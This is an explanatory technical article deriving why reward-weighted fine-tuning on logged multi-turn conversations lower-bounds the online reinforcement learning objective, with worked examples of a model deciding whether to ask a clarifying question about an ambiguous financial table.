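# Reward-weighted fine-tuning as a lower bound on the multi-turn reinforcement learning objective for language models

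## The online objective, the logged data and the fine-tuning loss

Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains a language model on recorded, scored conversations. It makes the model more likely to produce the messages it sent in those conversations, and conversations with a higher score, or reward, count for more. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, with a weight on each example. It is also a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its behaviour earns. The two are linked because, if no reward is negative, the weighted fine-tuning objective plus a constant never exceeds the average reward the model would earn in live conversations. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) derived this inequality for multi-turn conversations in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, and they call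 their method Refit.

### A model that may ask before it answers

Suppose a user gives a model a financial table and asks for the operating loss carryforward, but the table has different figures for 2018 and 2019. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses this case to show a common failure, in which the model picks an interpretation and answers instead of asking one short question to find out which year the user meant.

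Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, on ambiguous questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised the ambiguous ones, often in 60 to 80% of cases. When given only the question, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the way people rate replies causes this. Annotators who see only the next message tend to prefer a complete answer, even one that guesses what the user meant, to a question whose benefit comes a turn later. This preference is a reason to attach the reward to the whole conversation.

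Suppose, for illustration, that the two years are equally likely, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering at once then earns 0.5 on average. A model that asks first will always answer correctly, but asking needs some penalty, or a model could go on asking forever. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest multiplying the quality of the answer by a discount factor for every question. With a factor of 0.9, for example, asking once earns 0.9, which is 0.4 more than guessing. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question similarly, as the best expected outcome after hearing the reply minus the best expected outcome without it.

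### Trajectories and expected reward

The context x is what the model starts from, here the table and the request. At step t the model sends a message aₜ, the action, and receives a reply yₜ, the observation. The reply may come from a person, a program or another model playing the user. The trajectory τ is the full sequence of actions and observations in a conversation, and τₜ₋₁ is the part before step t. *Miles v0.1* (2026) notes that in single-turn work a trajectory is just one completion.

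A policy π assigns a probability π(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁) to each possible action, given the conversation so far. In a language model, the trainable parameters determine these probabilities. The trajectory reward r(x, τ) is a single non-negative number for the whole conversation, and it need not break down into rewards for individual steps.

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a policy produces a given trajectory of n steps is a product:

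π(τ | x) = ∏ₜ₌₁ⁿ π(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁) · p(yₜ | x, τₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The π factors come from the model, and the p factors come from the environment, meaning whoever or whatever sends the replies. Training the model does not change the p factors. In some settings they are trivial. For example, *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) answers every wrong solution to a mathematics problem with the same fixed message, so each p equals 1. With a real user, nobody can write down an expression for p, and much of what follows depends on not needing one.

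The expected reward V is the average trajectory reward when the policy in training holds the conversations itself:

V(π) = E_π[ r(x, τ) ]

Here E_π means the average over contexts and over the trajectories that π generates. V is the online objective, which reinforcement learning in live conversation is meant to maximise. A policy that asks about the year with probability 0.1, and otherwise guesses, has V = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. Asking half of the time gives 0.70, and always asking gives 0.90.

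### Why the online objective needs new conversations

The direct method is to estimate the gradient of V, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises it fastest, and to take a step that way. For any probability, ∇π = π · ∇log π. Applying this inside the sum over trajectories gives

∇V(π) = Σ_τ r(x, τ) · ∇π(τ | x) = E_π[ r(x, τ) · ∇log π(τ | x) ]

for each context. The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, and the environment's terms in that sum have zero gradient. What remains is the sum over turns of ∇log π(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁). In code, as *A²TGPO* (2026) describes, this means masking the observation tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes) out of the loss. *R³L* (2026) gives the finer version, in which each turn's term is itself a sum over the tokens of the reply.

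The resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, repeats three steps. The current policy generates a batch of conversations, each conversation receives a reward, and an update raises the log-probability of the actions in each conversation in proportion to its reward. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) credits Monte Carlo policy-gradient methods of this kind to a 1992 paper by Williams.

The difficulty is that E_π averages over conversations that the current policy generates, and every update changes the policy. After one step, the old batch comes from the wrong distribution. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking several steps on the same trajectories often produced destructively large changes to the policy.

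Generating new conversations takes a lot of computation even in the single-turn case. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can use up to 70% of the computing resources when outputs may run to 16,000 tokens. Further turns make this worse because each reply lengthens the text that the model must process next, and no turn can begin before the previous one has finished. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) timed an eight-billion-parameter model learning software-engineering tasks over many turns. Generating trajectories took 81.8% of the running time, even though it had four times as many graphics processors as the parameter updates. Increasing the number of processors for generation from 16 to 24 shortened it by only 10.3%. They estimate that even with unlimited processors, generation would take about 216 seconds per round, compared with 164 for training. These trajectories contain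 program output where a dialogue would have a user's replies, so the exact shares will differ for clarifying questions, but each turn still depends on the last.

In a dialogue, the model also needs a user to talk to. Researchers usually simulate the user because, as M R and colleagues point out, each trial conversation would otherwise take up a person's time. Training with a simulated user still takes considerable computation. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user while they trained a seven-billion-parameter model, with five conversations per prompt and at most three clarifying questions in each. A run of up to 300 updates took about 22 hours on eight H100 processors.

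### Using conversations from another policy

Offline reinforcement learning avoids the loop by collecting the conversations once. A logging policy π₀, often the model as it stood before training, generates trajectories, and the stored data set holds each context, trajectory and reward. These data can still yield V for a different policy. Multiplying and dividing by π₀(τ | x) inside the sum gives

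V(π) = Σ_τ π₀(τ | x) · [π(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x)] · r(x, τ) = E_π₀[ r · u ], where u = π(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x)

again for each context. This is importance sampling, and u is the likelihood ratio. It requires π₀ to give some probability to every rewarded trajectory that π can produce. A conversation the logging policy would never have is missing from the data, and no weight can supply it.

The unknown behaviour of the user does no harm here. Both policies face the same environment, so the same factor p(yₜ | x, τₜ₋₁, aₜ) stands above and below the line at every step and cancels:

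u = ∏ₜ₌₁ⁿ π(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁) / π₀(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁)

Only the model's own probabilities remain, and a computer can evaluate those exactly.

Suppose that in the example the logging policy asks the question 10% of the time, the new policy asks it 50% of the time, and they are otherwise identical. Conversations that contain the question have u = 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the others have u = 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.56 ≈ 0.70, which equals the V found above if u is not rounded. But the tenth of conversations that contain the question account for almost two thirds of the estimate, so a small sample with one too many or too few of these conversations would give a badly wrong estimate. The problem is far worse for long texts because the ratios multiply. If a new policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more probable, u is about 145.

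Schulman and colleagues' proximal policy optimisation (PPO) computes the ratio separately for each token and multiplies it by an estimate of how much better than expected that token was. It clips the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that pushing the token's probability further in the favourable direction does not improve the objective. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipped token ratios but replaces PPO's learned estimate with a score calculated from a group of outputs to the same prompt. The score is the output's reward minus the group's mean reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both algorithms use each batch for several updates and then need a new one.

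### The fine-tuning loss and KL divergence

Supervised fine-tuning uses no ratios at all. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it first among the methods that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, the one that teaches format and basic instruction following. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the example text, so minimising the loss means maximising log-probability. For logged conversations the objective is

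E_π₀[ log π(τ | x) ] = E_π₀[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁) ] + a constant

where the constant collects the environment's log-probabilities. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write its gradient beside that of the online objective. Both are averages of ∇log π. The online version averages over the model's own outputs and multiplies by the reward, while the supervised version averages over a fixed data set and has no reward in it.

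What imitation alone achieves is easiest to state with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The average runs over the first distribution, so the order matters. Take the two outcomes "asks first" and "answers at once", with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 under π₀ and 0.5 and 0.5 under π. With natural logarithms,

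KL(π₀ ‖ π) = 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51

The gap can be much wider. If π never asks, KL(π ‖ π₀) is only about 0.11, but KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite, because π gives zero probability to asking, which π₀ does one time in ten. There is also a practical difference. A divergence that averages over the policy in training needs new conversations after each update, while one that averages over a fixed distribution can use stored conversations. Mu and colleagues make use of this difference.

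The supervised objective equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π) plus a term that does not depend on π, so it is maximized at π = π₀. A model that fits the example log perfectly will ask 10% of the time and earn 0.54, the same as the policy that produced the log. Li and colleagues trained a supervised model on conversations chosen to include clarifying questions, but it never asked one on a benchmark of financial tables. After reinforcement learning, it asked a clarifying question on roughly 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones.

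Reward-weighted fine-tuning puts the reward back. It maximises the surrogate

J(π) = E_π₀[ r(x, τ) · log π(τ | x) ]

which needs neither new conversations nor likelihood ratios. In the example, the conversations with a question carry a total weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the others 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A weighted sum of log-probabilities is highest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, so the policy that maximises J asks one time in six. Its expected reward is about 0.57. That is better than the logging policy's 0.54 and a long way short of the 0.90 that always asking would earn. How far J can stand in for V therefore depends on three questions: under what conditions J plus a constant is a lower bound on V, how far below V the bound lies, and when the policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

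## Refit: the lower bound derived for multi-turn conversations

J plus a constant is a lower bound on V because a positive number is never smaller than one plus its logarithm. The rest of the proof is rearrangement. The result is Lemma 1 of the Refit paper, presented at NeurIPS in its final version as *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025). *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy, 2019) and *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (Liang and Vlassis, 2022) had already derived the bound for single decisions, such as which advert or film to show someone. *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (Le Roux, 2016) had applied the same inequality to whole trajectories in work on automated bidding for advertising space. Mukherjee and colleagues derived the bound for conversations, where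 the actions are text and the probabilities of the user's replies are unknown.

### From the likelihood ratio to its logarithm

For every positive number u,

u ≥ 1 + log u

with equality only at u = 1. The difference u − 1 − log u has slope 1 − 1/u, which is negative below u = 1 and positive above it. The difference is therefore smallest at u = 1, where it is zero. At u = 2 the two sides are 2 and 1.69, and at u = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.31.

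The proof starts from importance sampling, V(π) = E_π₀[ r · u ], where u is the likelihood ratio. Because r is not negative, multiplying both sides of the inequality by r keeps its direction, and so does averaging:

V(π) = E_π₀[ r · u ] ≥ E_π₀[ r · (1 + log u) ]

The logarithm of the ratio is log π(τ | x) − log π₀(τ | x), so the right-hand side splits into a part that depends on π and a part that does not:

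E_π₀[ r · (1 + log u) ] = E_π₀[ r · log π(τ | x) ] + E_π₀[ r · (1 − log π₀(τ | x)) ]

The first part is the surrogate J(π). The second is the constant C₁, which depends only on the rewards and the logging policy. Lemma 1 is then

V(π) ≥ J(π) + C₁

Putting π = π₀ into the right-hand side shows what C₁ is. The two terms in log π₀ cancel and leave the average reward of the log, so J(π₀) + C₁ = V(π₀), or C₁ = V(π₀) − J(π₀). This gives the lemma a more convenient form:

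V(π) ≥ V(π₀) + J(π) − J(π₀)

In the example of the ambiguous table, the logging policy has a 10% chance of asking which year the user meant, and its expected reward is 0.54. Counting only the choice between asking and answering immediately, J(π₀) = 0.09 · log 0.1 + 0.45 · log 0.9 ≈ −0.255, so C₁ ≈ 0.795. For the policy that asks one time in six, J ≈ −0.243. By the lemma, its expected reward is at least 0.551, and the true value is 0.567.

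Taking logarithms makes the estimate more stable. Ma and colleagues examined a log of 21 million adverts displayed by the company Criteo, in which the largest likelihood ratio was 49,000. They used importance sampling to estimate the value of choosing adverts uniformly at random. One part of the data gave 44.7 ± 2.1 and another gave 52.6 ± 18.7, where the wide margin came from the single record with the largest ratio. In the lower bound, that record counts for 1 + log 49,000 ≈ 11.8 times its reward. However, the bound no longer equals V.

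### From the surrogate to a fine-tuning loss

J still contains the probability of the whole trajectory, including the user's replies. Substituting the product of factors for π(τ | x) and taking the logarithm turns it into two sums:

J(π) = E_π₀[ r · Σₜ log π(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁) ] + C

C = E_π₀[ r · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, τₜ₋₁, aₜ) ]

Nobody can compute C for a real user, but training does not change it, so it can be dropped. The remaining term is the log-probability of the model's own messages, multiplied by the conversation's reward. Changing the sign gives the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with each conversation weighted by its reward. As in online training, the code leaves the user's messages out of the loss.

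C appears in an equation that holds for every policy, so J and the weighted fine-tuning objective differ only by a constant. They have the same gradient and are maximised by the same policy. C₁, however, appears in an inequality, and the difference between V and J changes with the policy. In the example, V − J is 0.795 for the logging policy, 0.810 for the policy that asks one time in six and 1.074 for the one that asks half of the time. The bound therefore does not support Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that "the online objective is optimized by maximizing the offline one". Maximising J in the example gives a policy worth 0.57, while the best policy is worth 0.90.

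### When the bound holds

The most important condition is that rewards are non-negative. If a conversation has a negative reward, multiplying by it reverses the inequality for that conversation, and the average may then lie on either side of V. Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes the lemma apply and raises V equally for all policies, which is why Liang and Vlassis remark that non-negative rewards can be assumed without loss of generality. But the shift changes which policy maximises J. Le Roux calculated that adding β to every reward adds −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π) to the lower bound, which pulls the trained policy back towards the logging policy. If every reward in the example were higher by 1, the weights would be 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 for asking and 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for answering at once. The policy that maximises J would then ask 12% of the time instead of 17%.

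Mukherjee and colleagues rescaled their rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which meets the condition that rewards not be negative. Their second method, Swift, uses standardised rewards, which can be negative, so it has no such lower bound.

The environment must also be the same in the log and in deployment. The factors p cancel from the likelihood ratio only if the user who replied to π₀ behaves like the user who will reply to π. If the log was collected with a simulated user, the bound applies to the reward earned with that simulator. The contexts must match too, because V averages over the kinds of request in the log.

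Trajectories that π₀ can never produce do less harm to the bound than to importance sampling. Le Roux assumes that π cannot produce them either, and so does *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which derives a version for rewards of 0 and 1. With non-negative rewards the assumption is unnecessary. If π holds some conversations that π₀ never would, then E_π₀[ r · u ] leaves out what they contribute to V. That contribution cannot be negative, so

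V(π) ≥ E_π₀[ r · u ] ≥ J(π) + C₁

Suppose a fifth of the conversations π produces follow an approach that π₀ never takes, and each earns a reward of 1. The importance-sampling estimate will be 0.2 too low, however large the log is. The lower bound remains valid, with a gap of at least 0.2. If instead π gives zero probability to a rewarded conversation that π₀ does produce, J is minus infinity, and the bound is still valid but uninformative.

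J alone is not informative either. A language model chooses among a finite number of tokens, so every trajectory has a probability of at most 1 and a log-probability of at most 0. With non-negative rewards, J is therefore never positive and V is never negative, so J ≤ V would hold even if the two were unrelated. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* states its bound in this form, with no constant added. Its right-hand side is the logging policy's success rate times the average log-probability of the successful examples, which equals J when rewards are 0 or 1.

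The constant C₁ makes a large difference for long texts. A conversation of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −347. If such conversations all earn a reward of 1, J is about −347, while V lies between 0 and 1. If the logging policy gave the tokens the same probabilities, C₁ is about 348 and J + C₁ is 1. For the same reason, the training loss can indicate how good the policy is only through its change from the logging policy's value, not through its absolute value.

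Finally, the bound may be exact. As long as π₀ can produce every rewarded trajectory that π can, the gap is

V(π) − J(π) − C₁ = E_π₀[ r · (u − 1 − log u) ]

No term in this average is negative, so the gap is zero only if u = 1 on every rewarded trajectory. Mukherjee and colleagues write that the bound is tight only when π and π₀ are identical, which is slightly too strict, because the policies may differ in how they divide probability among trajectories with zero reward. But if u = 1 on every rewarded trajectory, then V(π) = V(π₀), so the bound is exact only for policies with the same value as the logging policy, and it underestimates the value of every better policy. Ma and colleagues show that the gap is at most the largest possible reward times KL(π₀ ‖ π).

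### The improvement guarantee

Moving V(π₀) to the left-hand side of the convenient form gives

V(π) − V(π₀) ≥ J(π) − J(π₀)

If J is higher for the trained policy than for the logging policy, V is higher too, and by at least as much. In the example, when the model goes from asking 10% of the time to one time in six, J rises by 0.011 and V rises by 0.027. The argument holds for any number of turns and does not require a reward for each turn. Given enough data, raising J above its starting value cannot make the model worse than the logging policy, which is the main theoretical reason to use the reward as the weight rather than an arbitrary score.

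The guarantee works in only one direction, so a fall in J is not evidence that a policy is worse. For example, the policy that asks half of the time has J ≈ −0.374, far below the logging policy's −0.255, yet it earns 0.70.

J also does not reliably rank policies that are both better than π₀. A policy that asks 20% of the time has J ≈ −0.245 and earns 0.580. The policy that asks one time in six has a slightly higher J but earns only 0.567. Both satisfy the guarantee. The lemma compares a trained policy only with the logging policy, so it cannot show that the trained policy is close to the best one or that it beats one trained by another method.

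The bound also concerns averages over an unlimited supply of conversations, while a real log is finite. Le Roux's version applies to a sample, but it bounds the importance-sampling estimate of V, which can be far too high. Suppose the log has only one conversation for some request, and that conversation had a one in a thousand chance of occurring and earned 0.5. A model that memorises it completely gives it probability 1, so u = 1,000. The sample version of the lower bound is then 0.5 × (1 + log 1,000) ≈ 3.95, although no conversation can earn more than 1.

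Memorisation can also make the rewards irrelevant when each request has only one conversation. A model free to fit each request separately would then maximise the sample version of J by giving that conversation probability 1, whether its reward was 0.9 or 0.1. If a request had three conversations with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the model would give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and every other conversation zero. Real training stops well short of this, and the requests share the model's parameters, so the rewards do influence the result. The lemma alone does not determine how much of the guarantee still holds for a finite log.

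Ma and colleagues proved a version of the guarantee for single decisions that accounts for sample size. With high probability, the policy that maximises the sample objective improves on the logging policy by at least the largest increase in J achievable by any candidate policy, minus an error term. The error term shrinks with the square root of the number of logged examples and grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The formula is unlikely to give a useful figure for a language model, because the model has so many possible parameter settings, but it does show how the guarantee weakens as the log gets smaller.

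Ma and colleagues caution that although training does not require the logging policy's probabilities, computing J(π₀) does, so without them nobody can tell whether the guaranteed improvement is positive. They suggest fitting a model to imitate the log and using that model's probabilities instead. The logging policy is often unknown, as Mukherjee and colleagues note, but when the log comes from the developer's own model, the developer can record the probabilities.

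The last limitation is that fine-tuning can make a model worse if a different policy produced the log. Suppose the log comes from the policy that asks 10% of the time, but the model to be trained already asks half of the time and earns 0.70. Fine-tuning raises its J from −0.374 to the maximum of −0.243, at which point it asks one time in six and earns 0.57, much less than before training. This happens even though every step increases J and the final policy is better than the logging policy, as the lemma guarantees.

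The Refit experiments have a mild form of this mismatch. Mukherjee and colleagues generated three conversations per task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they went on to train. To make the log more diverse, they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The logging policy is therefore a mixture of the model's behaviour at several temperatures. Lemma 1 applies to this mixture, so the improvement it guarantees is over the mixture's average reward. The untrained model might already do better than that average at the single temperature a developer would use in practice.

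### Equal gradients at the logging policy

The gradients of the two objectives show what happens at the start of training and after it:

∇J(π) = E_π₀[ r · ∇log π(τ | x) ]

∇V(π) = E_π₀[ u · r · ∇log π(τ | x) ]

The second line is the policy gradient from the online objective, rewritten as an average over the logged trajectories. The two lines differ only by the factor u. When π = π₀, this ratio is 1 for every trajectory, so the gradients are equal. Le Roux proved that the bound and the true objective have the same value and gradient at the policy that produced the data. Maximising the bound therefore starts with Williams's policy gradient, but Le Roux points out that this holds only for the first update.

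In the example, the gradient is a single number, the rate at which the objective rises with the probability of asking. For V, this rate is always 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For J, it is 0.4 when the model asks 10% of the time, then falls to 0.18 at 13% and to zero at one in six (about 17%), where training on this log stops.

If a developer collected new conversations after every update, each update would be the first on its log, and the procedure would be REINFORCE. Refit is the opposite extreme, with one log for all of training. A developer can also train on a log until J stops rising, collect a new log with the resulting policy, and repeat. In the example, each round multiplies the odds of asking by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The model asks 17% of the time after one round, 26% after two, 68% after five and 98% after ten, when its average reward is 0.89. The guarantee applies to each round because the model that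 starts the round also produced its log.

Le Roux proposed a way to do this with less new data. After maximising the bound, his algorithm constructs a new one around the latest policy, using the old trajectories weighted by their likelihood ratios. He tested it on Cartpole, a standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with 25 attempts between changes of policy. Constructing several bounds per batch improved performance until the weights made the estimates too variable. To reuse the old trajectories, the method brings back the ratios that the logarithm had removed, but it keeps them fixed while maximising each bound.

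### The algorithm

Refit goes through the log one conversation at a time, computes

g = r · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁)

and moves the model's parameters by g times a learning rate. It stops after one pass, though more are possible. A conversation of n turns amounts to n fine-tuning examples with the same weight, so Mukherjee and colleagues needed only a small change to the supervised fine-tuning code in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. Unlike PPO, Refit needs no token ratios and no clipping.

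The sum in g is part of the derivation. Some fine-tuning code instead averages the loss over the tokens of an example, which divides each conversation's weight by its number of tokens. Training would then maximise the surrogate for r divided by that number, and the lemma would bound the average of that reward, not of r.

Giving every turn the same weight looks crude. If the model asks a useful question and then makes a slip in the arithmetic, the low reward counts against both messages. Over many conversations, however, the differences between turns do emerge. The total weight on an action at a given point in a conversation depends on the average reward of all the logged conversations in which the model took that action at that point. If nothing restricts the policy, the maximum of J is at

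π(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁) ∝ π₀(aₜ | x, τₜ₋₁) · E_π₀[ r | x, τₜ₋₁, aₜ ]

where ∝ means "proportional to". For a single turn this is the formula that Liang and Vlassis give, the logging policy's probability times the reward. With only three logged conversations per task, as in the Refit experiments, there is little averaging within a task, and the model has to learn which turns matter from similar tasks.

Even with unlimited data, the formula values each action by the reward the logging policy went on to earn. Suppose that in the example the logging policy misreads the table half of the time after hearing which year the user meant. Conversations with a question then earn 0.45 on average, less than the 0.5 for answering at once. The policy that maximises J will therefore ask 9% of the time instead of 10%, although asking and then reading the table correctly would earn 0.9. The same training teaches the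 model to read the table correctly after asking, because misreadings earn nothing and have no weight, but the first turn gets no credit for this improvement until a second log is collected with the trained model. In that log, questions earn 0.9, and another round of training raises their frequency to 15%.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples, but do not let them change the loss. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that Refit can still work there, by repeating examples in proportion to their rewards. They round the number of copies at random, so an example with a reward of 2.3 appears twice with probability 0.7 and three times with probability 0.3, which is 2.3 times on average. An example with a reward between 0 and 1 is included with a probability equal to its reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 beforehand would make the rounding less noisy without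 changing the policy that maximises J, but the data set would be about ten times as long.

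## A two-turn example: how far the bound lies below the true value

Because the lower bound replaces each likelihood ratio u with 1 + log u, it falls below V by

gap = E_π₀[ r · (u − 1 − log u) ]

as long as π₀ can produce every rewarded conversation that π can. The gap is also the improvement that the new policy really makes, V(π) − V(π₀), minus the improvement that Lemma 1 guarantees, J(π) − J(π₀).

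Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, recommends the expression in brackets for estimating a KL divergence from samples and describes it as the vertical distance between the logarithm and its tangent. Its average under π₀ is KL(π₀ ‖ π), because u averages 1 and so u − 1 averages 0. If every conversation earned a reward of 1, V would therefore be 1 for all policies and the gap would be exactly KL(π₀ ‖ π). With unequal rewards, the gap is a similar average, but conversations with higher rewards count for more and those with no reward do not count.

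### Ratios above and below 1

| u | 1 + log u | u − 1 − log u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.61 | 3.62 |
| 0.1 | −1.30 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 1.095 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 6.70 |

Near u = 1 the difference is about (u − 1)²/2, because u and 1 + log u have the same value and slope there. A conversation that becomes 10% more likely adds about 0.005 times its reward to the gap, and one that becomes 1% more likely adds a hundredth of that. For large u, the logarithm is small compared with u, so the difference grows almost as fast as u and reaches 94.4 at u = 100. For small u, −log u dominates, and the difference grows by about 2.3 each time u is divided by ten.

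Each of these figures is for a single conversation, and its effect on the average depends on how often π₀ produces that conversation. If u = 10, the logging policy produces the conversation a tenth as often as the new policy does, and the loss is 6.70/10, or 67%, of what the conversation contributes to V. The share is 15% for u = 2 and 94% for u = 100, and it never exceeds 100%, however large u becomes.

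The gap from small ratios has no such limit. If the new policy almost never produces a conversation that often earned a reward in the log, −log u is large and π₀ gives that term a large weight, so the gap can be many times V. Such conversations can lower the bound much further than those with large u, although Mukherjee and colleagues expect the bound to be loose because u may be large.

### The effect of length

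The ratio u for a conversation is a product over its tokens, so doubling the length squares it. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, u is about 21,000, while 1 + log u is about 11. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), a paper on training models to recover from failed tool calls, shows that if the logarithm of every token's ratio lies between −L and L, the product over T tokens lies between e^(−LT) and e^(LT). For L = 0.01 and T = 1,000, this range is 0.000045 to 22,000.

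That paper takes the T-th root of the product. The root stays between e^(−L) and e^L at any length, but V depends on the full product. Zhang, Ye and Jin (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, say that another method that normalises for length is also more stable numerically but departs from the exact correction.

The average of u over π₀ is at most 1, so a ratio of 21,000 does not mean that the average gap is in the thousands. To see how the average gap depends on length, suppose that at each token the logging policy chooses between two equally likely words, and that the new policy gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The KL divergence is 0.005 per token, which adds up to 5 over 1,000 tokens. If every conversation earns 1, then V = 1 and the lower bound is −4. With probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, the total divergence is 0.05 and the bound is 0.95.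 The gap grows in proportion to the length and with the square of the change per token. A small change to the probability of every word in a long conversation can therefore push the bound below zero, where it is no longer informative.

A developer who stored the logging policy's probabilities can estimate the gap by averaging r · (u − 1 − log u) over the log. In Schulman's test on two slightly different normal distributions, single samples of u − 1 − log u had a standard deviation of 1.4 times the true divergence, compared with 20 times for −log u. The gap is harder to estimate for long conversations, because much of the average of u may come from conversations so rare that the log contains none of them. The estimate will then usually be too low.

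### A log with two routes to a correct answer

The financial table example had a single decision, whether to ask. This second example has two turns that training might improve. The logging policy asks a clarifying question in 20% of conversations. After asking, it answers correctly half of the time. In the other 80%, it answers immediately and is correct one time in eight. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for asking.

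| Conversation | Probability under π₀ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, then answers correctly | 0.1 | 1 |
| Asks, then answers wrongly | 0.1 | 0 |
| Answers at once, correctly | 0.1 | 1 |
| Answers at once, wrongly | 0.7 | 0 |

The expected reward is V(π₀) = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and each route accounts for half of the successes. The result of weighted fine-tuning on this log depends on why the wrong answers were wrong.

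Suppose the failures were all the model's own mistakes. The request has one correct answer, and the model could learn to give it every time, whether it asks or not. The failed conversations have no weight in J, so the policy that maximises J gives them no probability and splits its probability equally between the two successful conversations, which have equal weights. This policy asks half of the time and is always right, so V = 1, the maximum.

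At this policy the bound is far below the true value. Each successful conversation has gone from a probability of 0.1 to 0.5, so u = 5, and the lower bound is

0.2 × (1 + log 5) ≈ 0.52

The gap is 0.48, almost half of V, yet maximising J has found an optimal policy. This is because all the added probability came from conversations that earned no reward, and taking probability away from those does not lower J.

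The figure of 0.52 depends on how often the logging policy succeeded. With rewards of 0 and 1, the lower bound is V(π₀) · (1 − log V(π₀)) for a policy that always succeeds and keeps the successful conversations in their logged proportions. The bound would be 0.99 if the logging policy succeeded 90% of the time and 0.06 if it succeeded 1% of the time, although the trained policy's true value would be 1 in both cases.

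The bound can also be the same for policies of very different quality. A policy that asks half of the time and answers correctly in 60% of conversations, by either route equally often, has a lower bound of 0.42. So does a policy that asks 90% of the time and is always right. The first policy makes both kinds of successful conversation three times as likely as in the log, while the second makes those with a question nine times as likely and leaves the others unchanged. The bounds are equal because log 9 + log 1 = 2 · log 3. A policy that always asks and is always right also has V = 1, but its bound is minus infinity because it never answers at once, which happened in half of the logged successes.

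### The same log when only the decision to ask can change

Now suppose that the failures in the same log were beyond the model's control. The request has eight equally likely meanings, so a guess is right one time in eight whatever the model has learned. When it asks, the user gives a usable reply only half of the time, and without one the answer is wrong. Training can change how often the model asks but not how often either route succeeds. If the model asks with probability q,

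V = 0.5 · q + 0.125 · (1 − q)

The expected reward increases with q up to q = 1, so the best policy always asks, and its expected reward is 0.5. But J depends on q through 0.1 · log q + 0.1 · log(1 − q), which is greatest at q = 0.5.

| Probability of asking | V | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (logging policy) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 50% (maximises J) | 0.3125 | 0.245 |
| 80% | 0.425 | 0.200 |
| 99% | 0.496 | −0.078 |
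| 100% | 0.500 | −∞ |

Weighted fine-tuning therefore stops at a policy with value 0.3125. A policy that asks 80% of the time has more than twice the value of the logging policy, but its guaranteed improvement is zero. The gap between the bound and the true value is 0.07 at the policy that maximises J, compared with 0.48 when every step could change. So the bound is closer to the true value in the case where maximising it gives the wrong policy.

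The large penalty near q = 1 comes from the successful guesses. Few guesses succeed, but those that do make up half of the successes in the log. Raising q from 0.99 to 1 would add less than 0.004 to V but send the bound to negative infinity.

A real clarifying question probably lies between these two cases. The model cannot predict which of the eight meanings the user intends, but it can learn to use the reply. Suppose the user always replies usefully, so any wrong answer after asking was the logging policy's own error. Fine-tuning removes those errors, so asking now always leads to a correct answer, while guessing still succeeds one time in eight. The model still asks only half the time, because J uses the success rates in the log.

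| What training can change | Probability of asking | V | Lower bound | Best possible V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 50% | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| The decision to ask and the answer after asking | 50% | 0.56 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Only the decision to ask | 50% | 0.31 | 0.245 | 0.5 |

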